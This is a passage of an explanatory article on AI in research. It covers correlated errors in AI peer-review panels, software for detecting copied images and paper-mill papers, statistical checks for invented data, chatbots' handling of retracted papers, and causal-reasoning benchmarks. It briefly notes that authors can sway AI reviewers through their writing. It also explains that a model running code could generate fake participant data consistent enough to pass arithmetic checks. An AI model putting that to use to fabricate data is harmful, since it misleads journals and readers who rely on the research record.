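Wei and colleagues tested whether different models correct one another's mistakes. They had up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the human record at each stage: independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, discussion among reviewers, and the decision of the area chair, a senior researcher who weighs the reviews.

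Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. Memorization may have helped, since many decisions on these papers were already public. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) shows that recent models can tell who wrote some decided papers from the title alone.

Combining the models added little. All eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the reviewers' errors.

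Suppose the tomato paper deserves a 5, and a typical reviewer's score is off by 2 points. If eight reviewers make independent errors, their high and low scores partly cancel, and their average is typically off by only about 0.7 points. Now suppose the reviewers are eight models that all overrate fluent writing, and the tomato paper is very fluent. Averaging still reduces the models' independent errors, but it doesn't remove the inflation they share, and adding a hundred more models with the same bias wouldn't either.

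For reviewers with equally large errors and a correlation of ρ between any two reviewers' errors, a panel of *n* is as accurate as this many independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of one third reproduces the lower end of Wei and colleagues' range:

| Reviewers on the panel | Typical error if independent | Typical error if ρ = 1/3 | Independent reviewers that the correlated panel is worth |
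|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.29 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.15 | 3.0 |

Adding a second model still helps, but all the models after the eighth together add less than one more independent reviewer would. Human reviewers' errors are also correlated, so the true correlation between models' errors is probably above one third at that end of the range. For example, if the correlation between human reviewers' errors were 0.1, the models' correlation would have to be between 0.31 and 0.40 to produce the measured range.

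After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts that pointed out missed weaknesses, and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Kim and colleagues found that strong models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the failure of the more diverse set less surprising.

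### Faults that the panel missed

The eight models' combined reviews also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In the study with 45 scientists, though, one human reviewer raised only 25.8% of another's points, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%. If three humans each independently caught 25.8% of the points, together they would catch about 59% and miss 41%. So the eight models' coverage, too, is roughly that of three people. This estimate is loose because the two studies covered different fields and may have matched points differently.

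Wei and colleagues' main measure of omissions also gives the models no credit for valid problems that only the models noticed. In the study with 45 scientists, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer raised. But AI reviewers also repeated one another's points more than human reviewers did. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviews scored 21.0% and pairs of human reviews scored 3.1%.

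Pooling reviews is more useful for finding faults than for scoring. Only one reviewer has to notice a fault for the editor to hear about it, whereas one perceptive reviewer's low score has little effect on an average of eight. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) reports a test with 100 planted errors in which the best single system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their lists.

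### How both studies can be right

King and Worthington compared one AI review with one human review. Wei and colleagues also found that one model does about as well as one person, but their results on adding more models were more pessimistic. An AI review can be the most useful single review an author receives, but a second AI review of the same paper mostly repeats the first.

If a journal that normally uses three referees replaces one with an equally accurate model whose errors are unrelated to the human referees' errors, the formula above suggests that the review will be as good as before. If it replaces all three with equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of one third, the models are only as good as 1.8 independent referees. The assumption of unrelated errors is optimistic, because a fluent paper can mislead both people and models, but replacing every human referee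 should still weaken the review more than replacing one.

The studies conflict on whether AI reviews omit important things. King and Worthington's judges hardly ever preferred the human review, which suggests that the AI's omissions seldom mattered much. Wei and colleagues found many omissions, but they relied on the human reviewers' judgment of what counted as a weakness, and some of those weaknesses were presumably trivial or mistaken. Specialists could settle much of this by reading the human and AI reviews of a paper and marking the points that would change its conclusions.

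### Recommending a decision

Acceptance decisions are noisy even without AI. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. A model that disagrees with an editor is therefore not necessarily wrong.

Some AI models review manuscripts much more harshly than others. For *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and other journals had already published. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews. New human referees might also have asked for changes, so this rate alone is hard to interpret. But the rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, and an author's chances should not depend on which model an editor uses.

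Wei and colleagues also had nine models act as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of that difference would appear even if the AI reviews were just as good, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. Still, an editor who gave all nine models the AI reviews would have seen no disagreement among them to prompt a second look at those 11.2% of submissions.

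AAAI-26 avoided this problem by leaving scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews, so people had to decide what the listed faults meant for the paper. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the computer-vision conference CVPR prohibits reviewers from using AI, while the language-technology conference ACL allows them to polish reviews with it. Such rules are hard to enforce. Voss cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the 76,139 reviews at ICLR 2026.

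Authors can also sway AI reviewers by how they write their manuscripts, and *Beyond Imitation* (2026) confirms that this weakness persists. A conference that did use AI scores to filter submissions would have to test its cut-off against human decisions and keep the model version fixed, as *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* recommends, because an update could change which papers pass.

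## Recognising fabricated data and unreliable sources

A well-fabricated paper lacks the inconsistencies that honest mistakes usually leave, such as a table that contradicts the text. Someone who never grew a tomato seedling could write up the greenhouse study with a sensible design, plausible averages and a cautious conclusion, and a referee who checked it line by line might find nothing wrong. To find grounds for distrust, the referee would have to compare it with other papers or with how real measurements behave, or look at the track record of the authors and the journal.

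*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of animal studies of treatments for brain injury after a type of stroke. Hundreds of compounds had reportedly worked in animals, yet doctors had no effective treatment for patients. One successful compound would not have raised suspicion, but hundreds seemed implausible, and the team dropped its original question to examine the papers' images. Of 608 papers, 243 (40%) were problematic, nearly all because the same image, or part of one, appeared as the result of different experiments.

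Specialised software now does much of this checking. General language models, which many researchers use to find and summarise papers, are much worse at it.

### Copied images

Biologists often present results as pictures, such as photographs of cells or western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. Reusing a picture is easier than doing an experiment, so the software looks for copies. *Learning to identify image manipulations in scientific publications* (2021) describes a typical procedure:

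1. Extract the figures from the paper.
2. Cut out the regions of interest, such as individual blots.
3. Pair up the regions and have a neural network judge whether the two images in each pair share content.

Commercial tools also compare a paper with earlier publications. Imagetwin, the tool that Aquarius and colleagues used, had about 75 million scientific images in its database by late 2024, more than any human reader could search. Of the stroke papers, 133 shared images with other papers.

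A match found by image-duplication software still needs a human check. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-year trial at 15 microbiology journals. A specialist inspected each match by eye, then subtracted one image from the other in Photoshop, which leaves solid black wherever the pixels are identical. Of 2,627 accepted manuscripts with suitable images, 248 (9.4%) contained duplications. Most were innocent, such as a placeholder left in by mistake, and the journals withdrew their acceptance of only six manuscripts.

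Chaturvedi and colleagues report a rate of 3.9% because they divide by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those the software didn't screen. They conclude that duplication is no more common than in 2016, when a search by eye found it in 3.8% of papers. But that search covered papers that mentioned western blots, so 9.4% is the fairer comparison. Either duplication has increased or the software finds copies that people miss.

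There is evidence that image-checking software finds more duplications than checking by eye. *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* found duplications in 115 of 715 papers, 41 of which were identified only with the help of the software Imagetwin. The software also found almost all of the papers that the biologist Sholto David had flagged by eye, according to Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023).

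False-positive rates are harder to establish. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* (Evanko) reports that editors at nine cancer journals using a rival tool, Proofig, sent authors 207 queries about possible duplications, of which only 12 (6%) were false alarms. The editors had already discarded the matches they considered wrong, so the tool's own rate must have been at least as high and was probably higher. Recall is also uncertain, because nobody has a complete list of the copied images in real papers. *Benchmarking Scientific Image Forgery Detectors* (Cardenuto and Rocha, 2021) explains that legal obstacles prevent researchers from building a public test from real tampered images, and instead presents one built from 39,423 artificial forgeries.

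### Images with no original

A search for copies can't catch an image that an AI system generated from scratch. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates western blots and showed 75 of its images to two molecular biologists and a computer-vision researcher who had served on misconduct investigations. The experts failed to identify 81% of the images as synthetic.

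Software did no better. Shao and colleagues tried six general detectors of AI-generated images on 360 synthetic blots that they had checked for plausibility. The best detector flagged 19% of the synthetic blots, but it also flagged 29% to 34% of real ones. Three others flagged none of the synthetic blots and almost none of the real ones. Imagetwin and Proofig flagged none of the few examples that Shao and colleagues submitted.

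The experts did spot at least 90% of the blots from three other image generators, but those generators are several years old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. A journal can still ask for the original files and lab records. The microbiology journals already did this in difficult cases, and missing original data was one reason for withdrawing an acceptance.

### Numbers that nobody measured

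Simple arithmetic can also expose invented numbers. The simplest check applies to averages of whole numbers. Suppose 20 growers rate a new greenhouse fan from 1 to 5, and a paper reports a mean rating of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 0.05. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can have a mean of 3.48.

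Statisticians call this the GRIM test. With *n* answers and a mean reported to two decimal places, only *n* of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur when *n* is below 100. The test therefore catches a randomly invented mean with probability 1 − *n*/100, which is 80% for 20 answers and zero for 100 or more. A failure doesn't prove fraud. If the survey actually had 21 answers, a total of 73 would give a mean of 3.476, which rounds to 3.48, and the only mistake would be the reported sample size.

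Final digits provide a second check. If a caliper measures stems to a hundredth of a millimetre and the stems differ by whole millimetres, the last digit is effectively random. Among 300 measurements, each digit should appear about 30 times, and usually between 20 and 40. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits and avoid others, so 60 sevens would be a good reason to ask for the raw data. An excess of zeros and fives is much weaker evidence of fabrication, because honest people round when they read a scale.

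A third check uses the table that describes the participants in a randomised trial before treatment begins. Chance alone decides who goes into which group, so the groups should differ slightly in age, weight and so on. Researchers can express each difference as a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large. In a genuine trial these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas invented groups often match too well. For ten unrelated traits:

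- all ten p-values exceed 0.5 in about one honest trial in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰)
- all ten exceed 0.8 in about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰)

Anyone who screens thousands of trials will find the first pattern by chance. Clusters of high p-values are also more common than these figures suggest, because real traits are correlated (tall people tend to be heavier).

All three checks work best against people who invent a summary table by hand. A language model that can run code can generate a row for every imaginary participant and calculate the table from those rows, so the means are always arithmetically possible. A suspicious reader then needs the rows to check whether measurements that should be related actually are, and whether the visit dates fall on days when the clinic was open.

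### Papers for sale

Paper mills are businesses that write fake manuscripts and sell places on the author list. Because they work in bulk, they leave patterns across many papers. Some papers contain "tortured phrases", which are awkward rewordings of standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. Others follow a template, with the same sentences but a different gene or cancer. Mills also group authors who have never worked together, and papers from a mill often cite one another, so screening can include a check for unusual networks of authors and citations.

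Authorship sales are especially hard to prove. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports on nearly 15,000 retraction records, mainly in computer science, that the doctoral student Anton Sokolov compiled. Direct authorship misconduct accounted for less than 2% of them, but sales usually take place in private conversations and leave no clear trace in the published paper.

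The largest recent screen for paper-mill articles looks for templated writing. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a small language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. In two tests on papers outside its training set, the model caught 87% of the mill papers. It wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers in the first test and 1% in the second.

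Scancar and colleagues then screened 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and the model flagged 9.9% of them. How many of those flags are correct depends on how common mill papers really are:

| True share of mill papers | Correct flags if the false-positive rate is 4% | Correct flags if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (an estimate for biomedicine as a whole) | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

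At these error rates, the model would flag 9.9% of cancer papers only if about 7% to 10% of them came from paper mills.

That estimate assumes that ordinary genuine papers are as easy to recognise as the genuine papers in the tests, which came largely from Nordic institutions and four elite journals. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from China, so it matters whether the model mistakes a regional writing style for fraud. Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers it missed, which Scancar and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But 47% of all papers in the tests were Chinese, and if few of the genuine ones were, then about nine in ten of the mill papers must have been. A share of roughly 90% among the misses is therefore to be expected whether or not the model is biased. A large sample of verified genuine papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals would be a better test.

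Three journals already use the model to screen submissions, but they never reject a paper only because the model flagged it. They also don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that paper mills can't learn which templates to avoid.

Language models may help paper mills adapt. The share of flagged papers rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and the number then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Publishers may have fought back successfully, or recent papers may not yet be in the database. More worryingly, mills may have started using language models to write each abstract from scratch after ChatGPT appeared, in which case they would no longer need templates or clumsy paraphrases.

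### Whether models know about retractions

Retracted papers are easier for general models to recognise, because a journal has already investigated them and published the result. The model only has to recall the retraction or look it up.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no internet access, but conditions were otherwise favourable because the retractions were among the most widely discussed and all dated from well before the models' training data ended. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18%, Gemma 3 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. All three missed the same 125 papers.

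False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers about full-text articles that had not been retracted. Even so, most claims of retraction would be wrong in ordinary use. According to Daily Baltic, journals now retract about two papers per 1,000. Among 10,000 papers, a model with these error rates would recognise about 3 of the 20 retracted ones and wrongly flag about 11 others. The details in its answers would not help a reader tell them apart, because the models got most details wrong even for real retractions. For one sound mathematics article, a model invented a full retraction notice with a journal name and accusations of plagiarism.

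Models do even worse when nobody asks about retractions. In an earlier study, Thelwall and colleagues had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

The same article covers a study by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references: 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions, 50 of his other papers, and 32 by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted, but only about 4.5% of those by his namesakes, so they seem to have treated his bad reputation as evidence of retraction. Reputation is a reasonable guide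 to which papers to check first, but it can't establish whether a journal has retracted a particular paper.

### Tools that search the literature

Access to search doesn't reliably stop AI tools from mishandling retracted papers. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked every tool for five things: an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five right for 8 papers, followed by Claude with 7. Three tools designed for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't get all five right for any paper.

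This was a strict standard, since one wrong answer was enough to fail a paper, and the testers also counted vague wording such as "heavily criticized" as wrong. The overviews are closer to how people use such tools. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning for 8 of the 15 topics and Microsoft Copilot for only 2, although a tool can also avoid this error by failing to find the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools did badly because several rely on their own databases, which may not be updated regularly.

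*AI misuse of retracted literature* compared general chatbots on retracted stem-cell papers and found large differences. ChatGPT-4o warned users about retractions most often, Grok 3 did so inconsistently, and DeepSeek rarely seemed to recognise the papers.

Search tools also have trouble with weak papers that no journal has retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) points out that a standard search ranks documents by their relevance to the query, which has little to do with how well their claims have held up. For example, many published psychology studies supported "ego depletion", the idea that self-control runs out with use, but a large replication later found little support for it. A research agent that is asked for ways to improve self-control and retrieves only the older papers will find a coherent and convincing literature. Chauhan assumes that 92% of published psychology hypotheses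 appear successful, while only about 36% of studies succeeded in a well-known replication project. Because the first figure is an assumption, the 56-point gap is only a rough guide.

### A disease that does not exist

Invented sources test distrust more directly, because the tester knows that every claim in them is false. In one test, researchers published information about bixonimania, a made-up skin condition whose supposed symptoms include sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots might have told a user with those symptoms in 2025 that bixonimania was a possible cause. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the false information as painfully obvious.

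The experiment shows that this can happen, but one invented disease isn't enough to show how often. The case is also unusual because at first everything written about bixonimania came from the hoax, whereas a false claim about asthma would appear alongside thousands of sound documents. A doctor would be suspicious of a disease that no textbook mentions. To do the same, a model would have to treat the lack of independent sources as evidence, which it doesn't do if it simply repeats the text that best matches the question.

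### Why models trust bad sources

Part of the explanation is that journals usually publish a retraction as a separate notice, while copies of the original paper remain in circulation. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific text for training language models. For 79% of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

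Training also gives a model no direct record of which documents are reliable, because the model learns from a retracted paper in the same way as from a sound one. It can get some clues about a paper's reliability from other texts that discuss it, which may be why the models in Thelwall's test recognised a few famous retractions.

Models also tend to accept the text they are given. When a model in Thelwall's test wrongly answered that a paper had not been retracted, its explanation was often that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. An abstract written before the retraction could hardly have mentioned it.

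People make the same mistakes. Gracia found that other works had cited 53% of a sample of retracted papers a year or more after the retraction. Gracia was able to confirm 24 of these citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results.

### Labels, lookups and removal

Models are much better at choosing the valid version of a text when they are told which version is the correction. Gracia gave five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union law, one with an official error and one with the correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four were right 99% to 100% of the time. The labels made the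 test easy because they nearly stated the answer, and retracted papers may be harder than laws. Still, the result suggests that the larger models lack information about which version is valid and will use it once they have it.

Retraction records are already public. The free catalogue OpenAlex correctly marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. A research agent could look up every paper before citing it, and a developer could add retraction labels to training data, although Gracia did not test whether this would work.

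Other proposals deal with models that have already learned a false claim. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests methods for deleting individual claims from a trained model. In one example, the downloadable model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently answers a question without properly accounting for later corrections. Chauhan suggests that developers of automated research systems should also score those systems on how they handle retracted work, because an evaluation that leaves this out may favour systems that ignore retractions.

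Chatbots still make this mistake at least occasionally. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, October 2026) describes asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed study as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. One example doesn't show how often this happens, and the larger tests above used models from 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do considerably better on average.

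Even a tool that looked up every paper would miss most of the fabricated literature if other fields resemble the stroke research. By July 2025, journals had retracted 19 of the 243 problematic papers that Aquarius and colleagues identified, corrected 55 and published expressions of concern about 7. Looking up all 243 would therefore have produced a warning for at most 81, or one in three.

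## Telling correlation from causation

An honest paper without errors can still mislead a reader who mistakes an association for a cause. Two things are associated if knowing one helps predict the other. One causes the other if changing the first would change the second.

Ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance rise together because hot weather, a confounder, increases both. Banning ice cream would therefore not reduce pool attendance.

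A collider is a common effect of two things, and selecting cases by it creates a false link between them. Suppose half of all manuscripts are surprising, half are careful, and the two qualities are unrelated. A journal accepts any manuscript with at least one of these qualities. Out of 100 submissions, it publishes 75: 25 both surprising and careful, 25 only surprising, and 25 only careful. Half of the surprising papers in the journal are careful, compared with all of the unsurprising ones. A regular reader might conclude that surprising results come from careless work, although no such link exists among the submissions.

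### A treatment that looks harmful

Imagine 1,000 patients with the same disease, whose doctors give a new treatment mainly to the severe cases:

| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

The recovery rate is 14 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated patients overall, but 10 points higher within each severity group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

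To estimate the causal effect, calculate what would happen if everyone received the treatment, and then if nobody did. Half of the patients have mild cases, so the recovery rates would be:

- with treatment: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%
- without treatment: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

In general, P(recovery | do(*t*)) = Σ P(recovery | *t*, *s*) P(*s*), where the sum runs over the severity levels *s*, and do(*t*) means that someone sets the treatment to *t* regardless of severity.

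This correction assumes that severity came before treatment and that nothing else confounds the comparison. Suppose doctors had assigned the treatment at random and it had turned many mild cases into severe ones. Severity would then be a mediator, a step between the treatment and recovery, and the overall figures would correctly show that the treatment does harm. The table would be identical in both cases, so choosing which row to use requires knowledge from outside the table.

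Data alone can sometimes narrow down the possible causal structures. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) compares three structures with three variables. In a chain (X causes Y, which causes Z) and in a fork (Y causes both X and Z), X and Z are related but become independent once Y is held fixed. Observations therefore can't distinguish a chain from a fork. In a collider (X and Z both cause Y), X and Z are independent but become related once Y is held fixed.

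### Reasoning from a list of correlations

Tests of causal judgment often mix three abilities:

- recalling known causal facts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer
- reasoning formally from stated dependencies, as in the treatment example
- reading a real study without claiming more than its design allows

A model can answer a causal question about smoking from memory, even if it doesn't understand confounding. Many testers therefore use letters or invented names for the variables, so that the model has no causal facts about them to recall.

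*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called Corr2Cause. Each question lists which of two to six variables, named A, B, C and so on, are correlated and which are independent, then proposes a relation such as "A directly causes B". The right answer is yes only if the relation holds in every causal structure that fits the list. Several structures often fit, so the answer to about 85% of the test questions is no.

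A model that always answers no would be right 85% of the time, so Jin and colleagues relied mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). Random guessing scores about 20 out of 100. The best of 17 models scored 33, and GPT-4 scored 29. When GPT-4 answered yes, it was right only 21% of the time, slightly above the 15% of questions for which yes is the correct answer.

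Extra training on about 200,000 similar questions raised the best model's score to 95. But the model had largely learned how the questions were written, and its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations and to 68 when they reversed the letters naming the variables, so that A became Z.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave them a prompt that outlined a standard procedure:

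1. Link every pair of correlated variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed.
2. Find the colliders, which reveal the direction of some links.
3. Work out the direction of any other link that can point only one way.
4. Check whether the proposed relation holds in every structure that remains.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. With a separate prompt for each step, they scored 84 and 80. The questions had been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. But o3-mini also found the links perfectly and the colliders almost perfectly, and it is very unlikely to have memorised these intermediate results, because the dataset's answers are only yes or no.

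Newer models without long reasoning have not made the same gains. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B scored 34.5 with its reasoning mode switched off, about the same as the best model of 2023. The difference in prompts may explain part of the gap.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

CLadder, also from 2023, states the causal structure and the relevant probabilities in a short story, then asks a yes-or-no question. Its questions cover the three levels of causal reasoning that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

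- association: do seedlings in windier spots have thicker stems?
- intervention: would stems thicken if someone moved the fan closer?
- counterfactual: would this thick-stemmed seedling have stayed thin without the fan?

CLadder concluded in 2023 that language models might still be far from reliable causal reasoning. Replacing the nouns in its questions with nonsense words barely changed the scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 9,866 questions generated with CLadder's software. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7%. GPT-5.5 did just as well on a new set of questions whose causal relations defy common sense, so recalled facts can't explain its score.

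Clarke and colleagues argue that formal reasoning may not explain the models' accuracy either. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as the question's length and its first two probabilities, and it scored 87%. Many questions about treatment effects require only a comparison of two numbers, and for one type of collider question the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect". Removing the background conditions and the causal structure from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, the answers became impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

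The small drop after removing the causal structure shows that CLadder seldom requires causal reasoning, but not that models are incapable of it. When Dai and colleagues generated their own intervention and counterfactual questions at random, simpler methods could answer 58% of them, often because nothing confounded the comparison. A model that can reason causally might still do well on such questions without the structure by assuming there is no confounder. The scores without probabilities are harder to explain, although part of CLadder uses stories in which the effect always points the same way, so a guess from the story would often be right.

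CLadder also has faulty questions. Dai and colleagues checked 50 and found two that lacked necessary information, five with ambiguous wording and one with a wrong reference answer. A flawless reasoner would score about 91% if it guessed on the first seven and its correct answer to the last was marked wrong. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher, and this may be because it relies on learned patterns. However, the sample is small, and an ambiguous question may still have an obvious intended reading.

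Another test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), has 1,200 counterfactual questions that use only invented names, such as Blaf and Ziklo. Its results are contradictory. Guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o scored 53% when asked directly and 76% when a prompt guided it through the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 52% in Clarke and colleagues' test, even with reasoning, yet Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, scored 68% without reasoning in Dai and colleagues' test.

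It would be odd if the small model were the better reasoner. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, which may have lowered the scores. The questions are also ambiguous, because "Blaf causes Ziklo" doesn't specify whether Ziklo can happen without Blaf. A model that allows for other causes might give the same answer to nearly every question, and since half of the correct answers are yes, it would score close to 50%.

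### Summaries that claim too much

CLadder supplies all the information needed for an answer, but real studies often don't. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such tests therefore don't measure whether a model withholds a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. Clarke and colleagues mention a more realistic test by Du and colleagues, which includes traps such as selection on a collider. The models' conclusions changed with the variables' labels, even though labels don't affect what a study's design can support.

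This restraint is harder to keep in a summary, because something has to be left out and the qualifications are easy to drop. A summary of the tomato study might turn "ten minutes of wind a day thickened the stems of 60 seedlings of one variety" into "wind thickens tomato stems".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

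Newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. The study dates from early 2025, so its rates may not apply to current models, but the trend gives no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

Turning an association into a cause is a different mistake from widening the scope of a finding. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) addresses it by training models to detect press releases that exaggerate a paper's abstract. The models did best when the abstract reported only a correlation, which phrases such as "linked to" tend to signal. They did worst when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a weaker one, as when "may thicken stems" becomes "thickens stems". Such software could therefore catch the crudest exaggerations but miss the removal of a word like "may".

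### Can a model learn about causes without intervening?

Some researchers doubt that a model trained on text can learn about causation at all. *CausaLab* (2026) describes the "causal parrot" concern, which Zečević and colleagues raised in 2023: a model may succeed by repeating memorised causal facts or following linguistic cues. One argument for a stronger version of this view has three premises:

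1. Different causal structures can produce exactly the same observations, as a chain and a fork do.
2. Telling such structures apart requires an intervention, such as moving the fan.
3. A model in training only observes text and never intervenes.

If these premises are enough, a model can learn which causal sentences people write but not what causes what.

The first premise is a mathematical fact about measurements of the variables themselves, but text contains much more than such measurements, including reports of interventions. A paper may state that researchers placed seedlings at random and that those beside the fan grew thicker stems. A person who reads about a drug trial can learn what the drug does without giving it to anyone, and nothing in the argument shows that a model couldn't do the same. Under the second premise, then, someone must intervene, but it need not be the learner.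 The third premise is also out of date for many models, which act and receive feedback during reinforcement learning and can run experiments as research agents.

Text can also teach a model how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a system trained only on passive data can learn general strategies for finding causes, if it can intervene when tested. Language models trained only to predict the next word could apply such a strategy after seeing a few examples of experiments with explanations.

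Part of the original argument still holds. A model that relies on reports inherits their mistakes, and it can't use them to settle questions about a system that nobody has experimented on. To answer those questions, an agent has to run its own experiments.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people and models on a small causal problem. Two of four objects could switch on a machine, either individually or only when both were present. Participants tested any combinations they liked, then named the two objects and the rule. When the machine needed both objects, GPT-5 got everything right in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 34 of 51 adults. When either object was enough, it did so in all 24 runs, compared with 48 of 51 adults. Weaker models did far worse, and DeepSeek's chat model solved only one of the 24 runs that needed both objects. Samiei and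 colleagues emphasise that models still lag behind the top human explorers, but they defined that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten its accuracy.

The same experiment suggests that intervening does help people learn. On the harder rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and saw the same results.

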